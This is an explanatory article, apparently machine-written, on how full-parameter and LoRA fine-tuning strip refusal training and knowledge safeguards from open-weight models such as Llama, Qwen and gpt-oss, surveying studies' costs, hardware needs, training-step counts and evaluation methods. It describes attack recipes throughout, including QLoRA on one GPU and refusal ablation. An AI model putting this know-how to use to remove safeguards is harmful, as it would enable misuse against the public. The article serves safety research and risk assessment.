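# Full-parameter and parameter-efficient fine-tuning as ways to remove safeguards from open-weight language models

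## What are open-weight safeguards, and how does fine-tuning change them?

A large language model produces text by repeatedly predicting the next token, which is a word or piece of a word. Its weights, the billions of numbers that training adjusts, store what it has learned. An open-weight model is one whose trained weights anyone can download, run and modify, such as Meta's Llama models, Alibaba's Qwen models and OpenAI's gpt-oss. Developers usually train these models to limit misuse, for example by teaching them to decline requests for help with a crime. Safeguards are properties like this that are trained into the weights. Fine-tuning means continuing the training with other examples, and anyone who has the weights can use it to weaken or remove the safeguards.

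Fine-tuning has two broad forms. Full-parameter fine-tuning allows every weight to change. Parameter-efficient fine-tuning (PEFT) freezes the original weights and trains a small number of added ones, most often with low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which needs much less memory. A defense is a method intended to make a safeguard survive changes to the weights. People may use either form of fine-tuning on a released model, so a developer who has tested a defense against only one form does not know how well it works against the other.

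### What release takes out of the developer's hands

An open-weight model is less open than an open-source one. Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026) point out in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* that most of the frontier models people call open source come without their training data or training code, so outsiders can run and alter them but cannot rebuild them. Open weights still let researchers examine the model directly, users keep sensitive data on their own premises, and people adapt the model to languages that its developer neglected. A company can open a closed model later, but it cannot undo a release.

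A company that serves a closed model from its own computers can use controls outside the model: it can filter inputs and outputs, check who its customers are, watch for abuse and withdraw a bad version. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) explains that very little of this control remains after a model's weights are released. A developer can publish filters alongside the weights, but users can switch them off. Nobody can monitor use centrally or recall a bad version. The paper gives the example of an April 2025 update of GPT-4o, which OpenAI replaced with an earlier version after outside testers found that it flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm. OpenAI can't do this for gpt-oss-120b, which people download more than three million times a month. The company acknowledges in its *gpt-oss model card* that once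 determined attackers have the weights, it can neither add mitigations nor revoke access.

After an open-weight model is released, the only safeguards that remain are those the developer built into the weights. Qi, Wei and colleagues (2024), in *On Evaluating the Durability of Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*, count such safeguards among the few ways left to limit misuse, and they call a safeguard durable if changing the weights cannot remove it or can do so only with much more difficulty. Users can edit these weights, so refusal tests on the released version are less informative to a developer than they seem. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks* (2025), OpenAI's study of gpt-oss, identifies this as the key flaw in the safety figures that usually accompany an open release, since an attacker can fine-tune the model before using it.

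### Refusal training and knowledge restriction

Refusal training teaches a model to decline harmful requests. The developer fine-tunes the model on examples of refusals, or has people or another model compare answers and then trains it toward the preferred ones. The model may still know how to answer the requests it refuses. Knowledge restriction aims to limit what the model knows, so that even a model willing to help with a biological weapon, for example, would have little to offer. In *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*, Tamirisa, Bharathi and colleagues (2024) make the same distinction and test their defense separately on each kind of safeguard.

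Developers can restrict a model's hazardous knowledge by unlearning, which alters a finished model, or by filtering the material out of the training data. *The WMDP Benchmark* (Li, Pan and colleagues, 2024) proposes an unlearning method that trains on two bodies of text. On hazardous text, training pushes the model's activations (the intermediate numbers that pass from layer to layer) in a direction that disrupts their normal content. On harmless text, it keeps them close to their original values. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) describes models of 6.9 billion weights trained from scratch on filtered data. The strictest filter dropped every document that contained at least two terms from a list of biology keywords, about 8% of the pretraining set. A milder filter used a small classifier to restore some of these documents in the later training material. Filtering did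 not harm general abilities, but the models could still use dangerous information supplied in the prompt, which limits the protection when a model can search the web.

To undo refusal training, an attacker only has to change whether the model uses what it knows, whereas a well-filtered model has to be taught the subject, which requires text that contains it. The evidence puts unlearning closer to refusal training than to filtering, since Qi and colleagues found that models often keep supposedly unlearned information in a form that is easy to recover. Filtering cannot replace refusal training. In the studies that Casper and colleagues review, it seems to work for whole fields of science and engineering and to do little for simpler tendencies such as toxicity or the refusal of harmful requests.

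### One step of fine-tuning

A training example for fine-tuning consists of a prompt and the answer that the trainer wants. The model assigns a probability to each token of that answer, given the prompt and the tokens before it. The loss is a single number for how badly the model predicted the wanted answer:

loss = −Σ log P(yₜ | x, y₁ … yₜ₋₁)

Here x is the prompt, yₜ is the answer's t-th token, and the sum covers every token in the answer. If a model with refusal training gives the first token of a compliant answer a probability of 1%, that token adds 4.6 to the loss (with natural logarithms). At 50%, it would add 0.7.

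The training software then computes the gradient, which measures how much the loss would rise or fall if each trainable weight increased slightly. A rule called the optimizer uses the gradient to change the weights. The simplest rule subtracts the gradient times a small constant, the learning rate. Most language-model work uses Adam, which also keeps two running averages for each trained weight, one of its recent gradients and one of their squares, and uses them to calculate each change. One round of this process, usually on a batch of several examples, is called a step.

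A few hundred training steps barely change the model if the learning rate is too low, and can damage abilities unrelated to safety if it is too high. Nothing in the procedure is specific to attacks. The developer may have used the same loss and optimizer to train the model to refuse, with different examples.

### Full-parameter updates, LoRA and QLoRA

Most of a language model's weights sit in large rectangular tables, or matrices, each of which converts one list of numbers into another. Write W for one of these matrices before fine-tuning and W′ for the same matrix afterwards. Full-parameter fine-tuning gives

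W′ = W + D

where D can be any matrix of the same shape. The set of changes that a method can make is its update class, and for full-parameter fine-tuning the class has no restriction at all.

LoRA restricts D. In the form that Hu, Shen and colleagues (2021), in *LoRA*, introduced,

W′ = W + (α/r)BA

Training updates only A and B and leaves W frozen. B is tall and thin, with r columns, and A is short and wide, with r rows, where r is the rank. The constant α scales the update, and with Adam, changing it has roughly the same effect as changing the learning rate. A starts with random numbers and B with zeros, so BA is initially zero and the model starts out identical to the one the developer released.

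For a matrix of 4,096 by 4,096, an ordinary size, full-parameter training adjusts 4,096 × 4,096 = 16,777,216 numbers. At rank 16, B and A together hold 16 × (4,096 + 4,096) = 131,072 numbers, or 0.78% as many. The optimizer has to keep running averages only for these, and *Bayesian Low-rank Adaptation for Large Language Models* (2023) names the memory needed for those averages as a key motivation for the method.

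Although LoRA trains only 0.78% as many numbers as W contains, the product BA has the full 16,777,216 entries and can change every entry of W. The rank limits how independently those entries can change. A reduces the 4,096 incoming numbers to 16, and B uses those 16 to produce 4,096 outgoing ones. The update can therefore respond to only 16 independent directions in the input and change the output in only 16 independent directions, whereas an unrestricted D has up to 4,096 of each. Raising the rank loosens this limit. At rank 2,048, B and A together already contain as many numbers as W. Hu and colleagues note that LoRA roughly recovers the freedom of full fine-tuning when it is applied to every matrix at the rank of the original weights and the bias terms are trained as well. They proposed low ranks because they hypothesized that adapting a model to a new task needs only a low-rank change.

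Using LoRA involves choosing which matrices to adapt as well as choosing a rank. *Safe LoRA* (Hsu, Lin and colleagues, 2024) adapted two of the matrices in each layer's attention mechanism, the part that relates tokens to one another, which is a common default. In ordinary instruction training, *QLoRA* (Dettmers, Pagnoni and colleagues, 2023) could not match full fine-tuning of a large model with that default. Matching it required adapters on all the linear layers, and rank then made little difference. A claim that a defense "resists LoRA" is therefore incomplete unless it specifies which matrices had adapters.

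Every LoRA update is also a permissible D in full-parameter fine-tuning. A full-parameter attack may still do worse than a LoRA attack, because the optimizer takes a different path when it adjusts 16.8 million numbers rather than 131,072, and attackers stop after a limited number of steps.

QLoRA (Dettmers et al.) applies LoRA to a compressed model, storing the frozen weights in about four bits each instead of sixteen. Four bits can distinguish only 16 values, so the method cuts each matrix into small blocks, scales each block by its largest entry, and rounds each weight to the nearest of 16 preset levels. The levels are spaced to suit the bell-shaped distribution that trained weights tend to have. The software expands each matrix back to 16-bit numbers whenever it is used in a computation. Gradients pass through the frozen weights to B and A, which remain in 16 bits and are the only numbers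 that change. QLoRA therefore allows the same class of updates as LoRA, applied to a slightly rounded copy of W, but uses less memory.

Hu and colleagues also compare LoRA with older parameter-efficient methods. Adapter layers are small trained layers placed between the existing ones. Prefix tuning trains a set of vectors that occupy positions at the start of the input. BitFit trains only the biases, the constants that a layer adds to its output. These belong to the original model, so BitFit fits the definition of PEFT a little loosely. Most attack studies that use a parameter-efficient method use LoRA or QLoRA.

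Unlike adapter layers and prefixes, a LoRA update can be merged into the original weights after training. Anyone can compute W + (α/r)BA once and save the result as an ordinary matrix. Hu and colleagues designed the method this way so that the adapted model would run as fast as the original. A merged model therefore has the same shape and size as the one the developer released, with no adapter attached, and need not show how its owner trained it. Someone with the original weights could subtract them and check whether the difference has low rank, but someone who only downloads and runs the model would not see that LoRA had been used.

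### The attacker

Tampering means changing a model's weights or internal activations so that its safeguards weaken. It can happen by accident, as when a business fine-tunes a model on harmless data and the model loses some of its refusals. The comparison between update classes mainly concerns deliberate tampering. *TamperBench* (Hossain, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) is a test suite that runs nine kinds of tampering against 21 open-weight models. It assumes an attacker who has full access to weights and activations, tries many training settings (a sweep), and keeps the most damaging result.

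Tamirisa and colleagues assume that the attacker has well below a significant fraction of the compute used for pretraining, because someone with that much could train a model without safeguards. They give 500 steps of fine-tuning as an example of a reasonable limit. This assumption covers both a hobbyist with one graphics card and a funded group with a cluster. For the largest models, only the funded group may be able to carry out the attack, since Tse and colleagues observe that just serving and fine-tuning these models takes substantial hardware and skill.

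Because the range is so wide, anyone who claims a safeguard is durable should state the limits of that claim. Qi and colleagues compare this to the rating of a safe. The TL-15 mark certifies that a safe withstands an expert with a limited set of common tools for fifteen minutes, but it doesn't cover other tools or longer attempts. A similar rating for a defended model would specify the attacker's tools, including the class of update, and would count training steps instead of minutes.

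### How studies measure the damage

The oldest measure for refusals is the attack success rate, the share of harmful test requests with which the model complies. The rate depends on what counts as complying. Hsu and colleagues count a success whenever the response contains none of a list of refusal phrases, which is easy to compute but also counts gibberish as a success. *A StrongREJECT for Empty Jailbreaks* (Souly, Lu and colleagues, 2024) shows how much this can matter. Earlier work had reported that translating requests into Scots Gaelic worked as a jailbreak (a prompt written to get around refusals) 43% of the time against GPT-4. When Souly and colleagues tried to reproduce this, the answers were mostly vacuous or incoherent. They then had five people rate 1,361 responses on a scale from 0 to 1. Searching for refusal phrases gave scores that were on average 0.48 higher than the human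 ratings.

Their own measure, the StrongREJECT score, uses a language model as the judge. It decides whether the response is a refusal (1 if so, 0 if not) and rates how specific and how convincing it is, each from 1 to 5 and then rescaled to run from 0 to 1:

score = (1 − refused) × (specific + convincing) / 2

A refusal scores 0 whatever else it contains. A compliant response rated 4 out of 5 for specificity and 3 out of 5 for convincingness scores (0.75 + 0.5) / 2 = 0.625. On average, these scores came within about 0.01 of the human ratings. *An Empirical Measurement of Jailbreaking Evaluators* (2026) compared six evaluators that all used the same judge model and found large differences in how well they agreed with people. StrongREJECT did consistently well, though a newer method, JADES, did better. Success rates from studies that use different evaluators are therefore not directly comparable,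 and small gaps between them mean little.

Souly and colleagues deliberately limited StrongREJECT to 313 requests that a person with internet access could answer well within an hour, to make grading reliable and to avoid spreading anything dangerous. A high score therefore shows that a model is willing and coherent, but does not show whether it could help with something rare and difficult.

The usual test for knowledge restriction is the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy (WMDP) benchmark, built by Li and colleagues. It consists of four-choice questions about biology, chemistry and computer security that are close to hazardous knowledge but don't contain it. (Li and colleagues report 4,157 questions, Tamirisa and colleagues 3,668.) Guessing scores 25%, so a successful safeguard keeps a model's score near that level, and an attack succeeds to the extent that it raises the score again. A low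 score suggests that the model lacks the knowledge needed for misuse, but Qi and colleagues found that WMDP accuracy was sometimes unrelated to whether a model had really unlearned the material. Nor does a high score mean that a model is dangerous, since it may be unable to put the pieces of knowledge together in the right order.

An attack can also score well on these measures by ruining the model. Hossain and colleagues guard against this with a utility constraint, which limits how much general ability the tampered model can lose if the attack is to count as successful. They allow a relative drop of 10% on MMLU-Pro, a test of general knowledge and reasoning, so a model that scored 40% before tampering must still score at least 36%. They found that without this limit, some attacks produced models that looked harmful by their StrongREJECT scores but had lost much of the ability that would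 make them useful to a criminal.

The 10% limit is a convention. When Hossain and colleagues relaxed it to 20%, the strongest attacks that qualified became more harmful, markedly so for two of the smaller Qwen models. They also ran MMLU-Pro on a sample of only 560 questions, so a drop from 40% to 36% is about 22 answers. Chance could therefore determine whether an attack near the limit qualifies. If LoRA and full-parameter training damage general ability to different degrees, the choice of limit can also determine which one looks stronger.

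## How cheaply has LoRA removed safety training?

In 2023, researchers used LoRA to remove refusals from a 70-billion-parameter Llama model for less than $200. A year later, another researcher did the same to its successor with under $2.50 of rented computing. Both prices are believable, but they cover different things. LoRA explains less of the drop than one might expect, because it saves a lot of memory but only a modest amount of computation.

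### Memory and computation

Full-parameter training usually runs the Adam optimizer in mixed precision. The model computes with 16-bit numbers, while the optimizer keeps a more precise 32-bit copy of each weight so that small changes can add up. Each weight then takes 16 bytes of memory: 2 for the 16-bit weight, 2 for its gradient, 4 for the 32-bit copy, and 4 for each of Adam's two running averages. A model of 8 billion weights therefore needs 128 GB, and one of 70 billion needs 1,120 GB. Large data-center graphics processors (GPUs) commonly hold 80 GB, so the smaller model needs two. The larger would fill fourteen and leave no room for the activations that training must also store, so in practice it needs sixteen, or two machines of eight.

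With LoRA, the frozen weights need no gradients, 32-bit copies or optimizer averages. The weights of a 70-billion-weight model take 140 GB in 16-bit form and 35 GB in four-bit form. The adapters still need 16 bytes per number, but if they hold 0.5% as many numbers as the model, they take only 5.6 GB for 350 million numbers. Activations need additional memory, which depends mainly on how much text the model processes at once. With short examples, the four-bit model can be fine-tuned on one 80 GB GPU.

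LoRA reduces computation much less, from about 6 operations per weight per token to about 4. In full fine-tuning, each weight takes two operations to make the prediction (one multiplication and one addition), about two more to pass the error signal back through the layers, and another two to compute the weight's gradient. LoRA skips only the gradient computation for the frozen weights, because it still has to pass the error signal back through the frozen layers to reach the adapters.

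Training a 70-billion-weight model for one pass over 5,000 examples of 500 tokens each (2.5 million tokens) takes 6 × 70 billion × 2.5 million ≈ 1.05 × 10¹⁸ operations with full-parameter fine-tuning and 0.7 × 10¹⁸ with LoRA. QLoRA saves less computation than LoRA because it also has to expand the four-bit weights. At 150 trillion operations a second, a realistic sustained rate for a data-center GPU, the full-parameter job takes just under two GPU-hours and the LoRA job about 80 GPU-minutes. At a 2023 rate of $1.50 per GPU-hour, they would cost about $3 and $2. Splitting the work across sixteen GPUs loses some efficiency, and loading the model takes time, but an hour on all sixteen would still cost only $24.

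Full-parameter training can also use less memory than 16 bytes per weight. Storing each of Adam's averages in 8 bits instead of 32 reduces the total to 10 bytes. Dropping the 32-bit copy of the weights as well reduces it to 6, or 420 GB for 70 billion weights, which fits on one machine with eight 80 GB GPUs. Without that copy, however, small changes to the 16-bit weights can be lost to rounding. Other software moves the averages into the computer's ordinary memory, which is slower, or applies each layer's gradient immediately and discards it. Smaller models don't need these methods. *Does Fine-Tuning Undo Activation Steering?* (2026) ran all of its training as full-parameter updates on four 80 GB GPUs, which have room for about 20 billion weights at 16 bytes each, before activations.

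LoRA matters most to someone who has only one GPU or can't run a training job across several. For an attacker who can rent and operate a large machine, the difference in rental cost between LoRA and full-parameter fine-tuning is small.

### Llama 2-Chat in 2023

Lermen, Rogers-Smith and Ladish (2023), in *LoRA Fine-tuning Efficiently Undoes Safety Training in Llama 2-Chat 70B*, attacked all three sizes of Meta's Llama 2-Chat (7, 13 and 70 billion weights). They generated harmful requests with compliant answers and trained quantized LoRA adapters on them, using one GPU. They stored each frozen weight in eight bits, and the largest model needed 70 to 80 GB of memory. The revised paper of May 2024 also covers Mistral's Mixtral model, for which they used four bits per weight.

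The original models refused almost all of the 520 harmful instructions in AdvBench. The fine-tuned 70-billion-weight model refused 5, about 1%. The team also wrote its own test, RefusalBench, with 783 harmful requests in seven categories. The original 70-billion-weight model refused 744 of these (95%) and the fine-tuned one refused 5 (0.6%). Adding 103 requests about copyright, which the training data didn't cover, raised the fine-tuned model's refusal rate to only 1.9%.

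The refusal rates from before fine-tuning are less certain than those from after. *LoRA Fine-tuning Efficiently Undoes Safety Training from Llama 2-Chat 70B*, an earlier account of the work, reported 618 refusals (79%) from the original model on the same 783 requests and 3 from the fine-tuned model. A simple change to the prompt, without any training, also reduced the original models' refusals on AdvBench to between 35% and 55%. The fine-tuned models with 7 and 70 billion weights refused nothing under the same prompt, so compared with the prompt change, fine-tuning mostly made compliance more reliable.

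Scores on tests of general ability hardly changed. The 70-billion-weight model went from 0.62 to 0.63 on MMLU, an exam in many subjects, and from 0.82 to 0.83 on HellaSwag, in which the model picks the most likely continuation of a short description. Mixtral lost about 0.7 percentage points on each. Both tests are multiple-choice, and later work suggests that such tests can miss damage to written answers.

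*BadLlama* (Gade, Lermen and colleagues, 2023), by a closely related team, reports fine-tuning the 13-billion-weight Llama 2-Chat to remove its safeguards without LoRA or other parameter-efficient methods. It puts the cost below $200, at $1.50 per GPU-hour. The refusal rate on AdvBench fell from 99.03% to 2.11%. Given three tries at each instruction, the fine-tuned model complied with every one at least once. On RefusalBench, three contractors judged the answers without knowing which model had written them. The fine-tuned model followed about 99.5% of requests in most categories and 90% of those for hate speech. It did slightly worse than the original on most of eight ability benchmarks.

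Accounts differ on whether this was full-parameter training. Volkov (2024), in *Badllama 3*, describes the 2023 work as 8-bit QLoRA, but the original paper's wording and the list of models in Lermen's earlier account suggest that it was full-parameter. The group made its 7- and 13-billion-weight models both with and without LoRA, and its 70-billion-weight model only with LoRA, so Volkov may have had the LoRA version in mind. The paired models could have given a direct comparison of the two update classes at two sizes, but neither paper makes that comparison.

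The first version of the LoRA paper gives a cost of less than $200 "per model". If that wording is right, LoRA and full-parameter fine-tuning have the same published upper limit on cost for a model with 13 billion weights, since BadLlama also cost less than $200. The true costs could still differ a good deal. *unRLHF* (Gade, Ladish and Lermen, 2023) gives about $160 for the BadLlama run, or about 107 GPU-hours at $1.50 an hour.

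That is far more than the training should have needed. Volkov puts BadLlama's training set at about 18,000 question-and-answer pairs. If each pair is 500 tokens long, one pass through the set should take between one and two GPU-hours for full-parameter training of a 13-billion-parameter model at the speed assumed above. Several passes would take several hours. Most of the $160 therefore probably reflects slow software or extra training, and an efficient full-parameter run would have cost much less.

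The closest figure for the cost of full-parameter removal at 70 billion weights is an extrapolation by Volkov. The Alpaca project spent 24 GPU-hours fine-tuning a 7-billion-weight model, and Volkov scales this up to 65 billion weights, which gives more than 200 GPU-hours. That would cost about $335 at $1.50 per GPU-hour. This is only a guess at the cost of an attack, because Alpaca was an ordinary instruction-training project.

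### Llama 3 in minutes

Volkov, of Palisade Research, also removed the safety training from Llama 3, using QLoRA. On one A100 GPU, this took 5 minutes and cost less than $0.50 for the 8-billion-parameter model, and took 45 minutes and cost less than $2.50 for the 70-billion-parameter model. The process also worked for the smaller model on a free Google service, where it took half an hour.

He used HarmBench, a standard set of harmful requests, to measure compliance, with a classifier scoring the models' answers. The smaller model's compliance rose from 3.6% to 96.4% on chemical and biological requests and from 17.9% to 86.6% on cybercrime. The larger model's rose from 7.1% to 96.4% on chemical and biological requests and from 38.8% to 100% on cybercrime.

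Volkov concludes that the models kept their abilities, but his figures only partly support this. On a shortened version of MMLU, the 8-billion-parameter model fell from 58.0 to 57.5, and the 70-billion-parameter model rose from 72.3 to 74.3. On GSM8K, a test of multi-step arithmetic problems, the smaller model fell from 76.0 to 67.6 and the larger from 91.6 to 87.0. The smaller model lost 11% of its original score, which would exceed the 10% limit that Hossain and colleagues applied to a different test. The shortened benchmarks estimate a full score from a small sample of questions, so some of the drop may be chance.

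The paper traces a fall in the GPU time required, from hundreds of hours in 2022 to tens in 2023 and minutes in 2024. The first figure is the Alpaca extrapolation, and the second comes from private communication with the BadLlama team. The models also get smaller, from 65 billion weights to 13 billion to 8 billion, because Volkov compares models with similar MMLU scores. He also used about 5,000 better examples alongside the older 18,000, and faster software that he credits with cutting training time by a factor of eight.

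LoRA has contributed less to the fall in training time, from hundreds of hours to minutes, than Volkov implies. He writes that it cuts the number of trained weights, "and, by extension, training cost", by three to four orders of magnitude. He is right about the number of weights, but training cost does not fall in proportion, because the frozen weights still require most of the computation they would in full-parameter fine-tuning. Most of the fall comes from smaller models, smaller datasets and better software, all of which a full-parameter attacker can also use.

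Volkov also tried two other methods. One changes the model's activations at selected positions and trains 10 to 30 times fewer parameters than LoRA. The other, refusal ablation, involves no training and instead finds a direction in the activations that separates harmful from harmless prompts, then removes it from the model. He estimates that both methods cut computing time by a further factor of three to five, with similar HarmBench scores on the smaller model.

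### Larger models and gpt-oss

In *The Safety Gap Toolkit*, Dombrowski, Bowen and colleagues (2025) extended this work to 405 billion weights, removing safeguards from Llama 3 and Qwen 2.5 models on a machine with eight 80 GB GPUs. The toolkit also supports full-parameter training, but they used LoRA for all the published results. With LoRA and 16-bit weights, the machine could handle models of up to about 300 billion weights, whereas full-parameter training, at 16 bytes per weight, would run out of memory at 40 billion. To fit the 405-billion-weight model, they stored its weights in eight bits.

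The harmful training set held only 51 requests with compliant answers, and no model trained on it for more than 24 steps. To measure compliance, the team wrote new questions about biological, chemical and cyber attacks and scored the answers with the StrongREJECT evaluator. They measured knowledge with WMDP, taking whichever of the four choices the model considered most probable, so that a refusal could not hide what it knew. Finally, another language model graded its answers to 100 harmless trivia questions. These are the results for biology, before and after training on the harmful set:

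| Model | Compliance | WMDP biology accuracy | Quality of trivia answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | 2% → 58% | 57% → 57% | 80% → 58% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0% → 73% | 73% → 73% | 93% → 70% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 18% → 78% | 82% → 82% | 97% → 84% |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 3% → 80% | 85% → 85% | 97% → 92% |
| Qwen 2.5 0.5B | 74% → 51% | 51% → 45% | 69% → 55% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 43% → 98% | 75% → 75% | 93% → 88% |
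| Qwen 2.5 72B | 21% → 92% | 84% → 84% | 97% → 89% |

The multiple-choice scores barely changed, but the quality of written answers fell by 22 or 23 points in the two smallest Llama models. The earlier claims of undamaged ability call for caution because they rested largely on multiple-choice tests. The smallest Qwen model already complied with most harmful requests, but training on harmful answers made it less compliant by this measure, perhaps because its answers became too poor to count.

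LoRA seems to damage written answers less in larger Llama models, but the largest is not strictly comparable because its adapters covered all the linear layers, while the others' covered only the attention matrices. Where refusal ablation worked, it did better than LoRA on both compliance and answer quality. It raised Llama 3.1 8B's compliance to 98% and lowered its trivia quality by one point. It failed on the smallest Qwen model, and Dombrowski and colleagues could not produce a good version of the 405-billion-parameter model. They give no dollar figures.

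Before releasing gpt-oss-120b, OpenAI removed its refusals using reinforcement learning, in which the model writes answers and training makes the rewarded ones more likely. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025) reports that rewarding compliance with unsafe requests reduced refusals to nearly 0%, while the model kept its scores on tests such as GPQA, a set of hard science questions. The paper does not report what this training cost. *Discovering Jailbreaks via Curriculum of Models* (2026) reports costs of about $5 for generating training data and $4 for training a LoRA that weakened the same model's refusals.

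A cost of nine dollars for a model of this size fits the trend, but the figure comes without a comparable cost for full-parameter fine-tuning. Hossain and colleagues include models with 32 and 70 billion weights in their tests, but they rank attacks by harmfulness and how much ability the model retains, not by cost.

### What the prices include

| Removal | Stated cost | What it covers | What it leaves out |
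|---|---|---|---|
| Gade and colleagues, Llama 2-Chat 13B, apparently full-parameter | under $200 | GPU time for training | data, earlier attempts, human raters, labor |
| Lermen and colleagues, Llama 2-Chat and Mixtral, LoRA | under $200 | synthetic data and GPU rental | human annotation, labor |
| Volkov, Llama 3 70B, QLoRA | under $2.50 | 45 minutes on one GPU | data from earlier projects, evaluation, labor |
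| *Discovering Jailbreaks via Curriculum of Models*, gpt-oss-120b, LoRA | about $9 | synthetic data and training | evaluation, labor |

*Is it RL or Data?* (2026), a study outside safety research that trained models to do mathematics, gives a rough idea of how large the missing items are because it recorded every GPU-hour it used. In one part of the experiment, the chosen run took 21.3 GPU-hours and the eight rejected settings took 30.1. With evaluation, the total was 53.1, or 2.5 times the chosen run. In another part, the chosen run took 5.9 GPU-hours and the total was 26.3, or about 4.5 times as much. If that second ratio applied to Volkov's search, $2.50 would become roughly $11.

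Data could cost more than training. *Simulating Complex Multi-Turn Tool Calling Interactions in Stateless Execution Environments* (2026) reports a cost of about 1.5 cents per synthetic training conversation. At that price, 5,000 conversations, roughly the size of Volkov's better dataset, would cost $75. Those conversations are probably longer than question-and-answer pairs, and the $5 spent on data for gpt-oss-120b suggests that an attacker could spend much less. Automatic evaluation is also cheap. *A Granular Study of Safety Pretraining under Model Abliteration* (2025) spent $5.07 on having GPT-5 check 2,000 answers for refusals.

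Labor can cost far more than GPU time. Gade and colleagues describe a summer's work in which their first method failed. They first tried to make Alpaca, an instruction-trained model, behave like a raw pretrained one again. This cost only about $50 for 7 billion weights, but the results depended heavily on the training settings, and the output was often repetitive. Lermen wrote in an earlier account that one engineer did most of the LoRA work "in a reasonable amount of time". Volkov began *Badllama 3* as a project on an AI alignment course, where participants had four weeks. Even ten hours a week at an assumed $50 an hour would come to $2,000 over four weeks, or 800 times the GPU bill.

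Much of that labor went into research, though, such as writing benchmarks and comparing methods, which an attacker following a known recipe can skip. Someone who just wants a model without refusals has almost no work to do, because others have already made such models. Gade and colleagues compared BadLlama with an "uncensored" Llama 2 that anyone could download. Volkov notes that a good version of Llama 3 70B with its refusals removed appeared publicly 20 days after the original model.

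The work also has to be done only once, because the result can be shared, and adapters are somewhat easier to share than full models. Volkov's adapters take up less than 100 MB, and anyone with a copy of Llama 3 can add one. A full-parameter version of a 70-billion-weight model is a 140 GB file in 16 bits. That is less convenient to share, but public hosting sites already carry complete modified models.

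For an open-weight developer, the exact price of the first removal matters less than its order of magnitude. Gade told readers that he had been fairly sure the attack would work and had wanted to find out what resources it took. Gade and colleagues estimate that pretraining the 13-billion-parameter Llama 2 cost about $553,000 in computing, more than 2,700 times their $200 ceiling for removing its safety training. Meta had also hired over 350 people for the first stage of that training.

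### Compliance and capability

Anyone can remove the refusals for a few dollars, but the result is dangerous only if the underlying model could give serious help to someone trying to do harm. The price of a LoRA run is not evidence that it could.

The early studies contain hints of the gap. Lermen compared how his smallest and largest models answered the same request for a catastrophic plan. Both complied, but the smaller model's plan listed developing a plan as its second step.

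Volkov's results on copyright requests incidentally test capability, because HarmBench counts a success only if the model reproduces the protected text. Training a model to comply can't make it recite text it hasn't memorized. After QLoRA, the success rate fell from 33% to 32% for the 70-billion-weight model and from 27% to 17% for the 8-billion-weight one.

Dombrowski and colleagues tried to measure compliance and knowledge together by multiplying compliance by WMDP accuracy. The original Llama models mostly scored below 0.05 for biology. After training on the 51 harmful examples, the score was about 0.33 for the 1-billion-weight model (0.58 × 0.57), 0.53 at 8 billion and 0.68 at 405 billion. Removing safety training exposes more knowledge in a larger model because the larger model contains more of it.

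The absolute numbers are harder to interpret. A model that agrees to every request and guesses on WMDP would score 0.25, not far below the 1-billion-weight model's 0.33. The calculation also assumes that a model is as good at dangerous open-ended questions as at harmless multiple-choice ones. Dombrowski and colleagues acknowledge that the calculation may overestimate the danger if this assumption is false.

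A second objection is that a capable model without refusals might add little to what people can already get. One reader of Lermen's account argued at the time that the information is easier to find with a search engine, and another that a criminal could disguise the purpose of a request and use an ordinary chatbot. Lermen replied that it is hard to imagine how someone would disguise a request to write a threat or produce anthrax, and that later models would probably detect the disguise. An even simpler option with Llama 2 was to start from the versions Meta had released without chat or safety training, though these would need more training to be useful.

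Wallace and colleagues removed the refusals from gpt-oss-120b, then trained it further to be as capable as possible in biology and cybersecurity, with web browsing for biology and a coding environment for security challenges. They assumed an attacker with technical expertise, specialist data and a computing budget of perhaps seven figures. A seven-figure budget is at least 100,000 times the $9 cost of the LoRA that weakened the same model's refusals.

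Refusals were the main obstacle on only some of the tests. On one set of long-form biology questions, the released model scored 0 because it refused to answer, while the fully trained version scored above the human expert baseline. On debugging laboratory protocols, the fully trained version stayed below the experts even though some of its training data targeted that weakness. Overall, it did worse than o3, a closed model that OpenAI had judged to be below its "High" risk level in both biology and cybersecurity. On most of the biology tests, some other open-weight model already scored at or near the level of gpt-oss.

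OpenAI had an interest in the outcome, since the findings contributed to its decision to release the model, but the study is fairly candid about its limits. Wallace and colleagues did not give the rival open-weight models the same treatment, so they probably underestimate what those models could do. The finding also covers only one model, from August 2025, and a more capable one could fail the same test. None of the prices for removing refusals includes the cost of restoring knowledge that a developer has filtered out or unlearned.

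## Which method removes refusals more completely, and which does more damage?

Full-parameter fine-tuning and LoRA remove refusals about equally well when an attacker tunes the settings for each. In the largest comparison, their average StrongREJECT scores differ by 0.01. The evidence on damage is more limited and less consistent. Full-parameter training can severely damage a model's general abilities if the settings are poor. LoRA seems less prone to this, but in one study the LoRA versions came out slightly worse.

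### The largest comparison

TamperBench, the test suite by Hossain and colleagues, covers 21 models with 0.6 to 8 billion weights. Sixteen are ordinary Llama, Qwen and Mistral releases, and five are versions of Llama-3-8B-Instruct with added defenses. Eight of the nine attacks fine-tune the model, and the ninth adds optimized vectors to the prompt without changing the weights. Two of the fine-tuning attacks can be compared directly because each trains on 1,350 examples of the same kind of harmful data. One updates every weight, and the other trains LoRA adapters on all the attention and feed-forward matrices, which avoids the weakness of adapting only two matrices per layer.

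Hossain and colleagues ran 40 trials for each model and fine-tuning attack, or about 6,700 training runs in total. A search program used the results of earlier trials to choose settings for later ones. It could vary the learning rate over a thousandfold range, the number of training steps from 16 to 1,024, and the LoRA rank from 8 to 64. From each set of 40 trials, the team kept the one with the highest StrongREJECT score among those within the 10% limit on lost MMLU-Pro performance.

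Separate searches matter because full-parameter training usually needs a lower learning rate than LoRA, so a single shared rate would probably favor one of them. LoRA is still at a slight disadvantage because it has one more setting to explore in the same 40 trials.

Full-parameter fine-tuning reached a mean StrongREJECT score of 0.82 and LoRA 0.81. A refusal scores zero, so on the benchmark's 313 requests a difference of 0.01 equals about three refusals. Changing the evaluator can shift the score far more. An earlier version of the paper reported an average of 0.83 for Qwen3-8B-Base across the malicious attacks, with a general-purpose language model as the judge. A smaller model trained to imitate those judgments gave 0.70. A gap of 0.01 is therefore too small to show that full-parameter training is the stronger attack.

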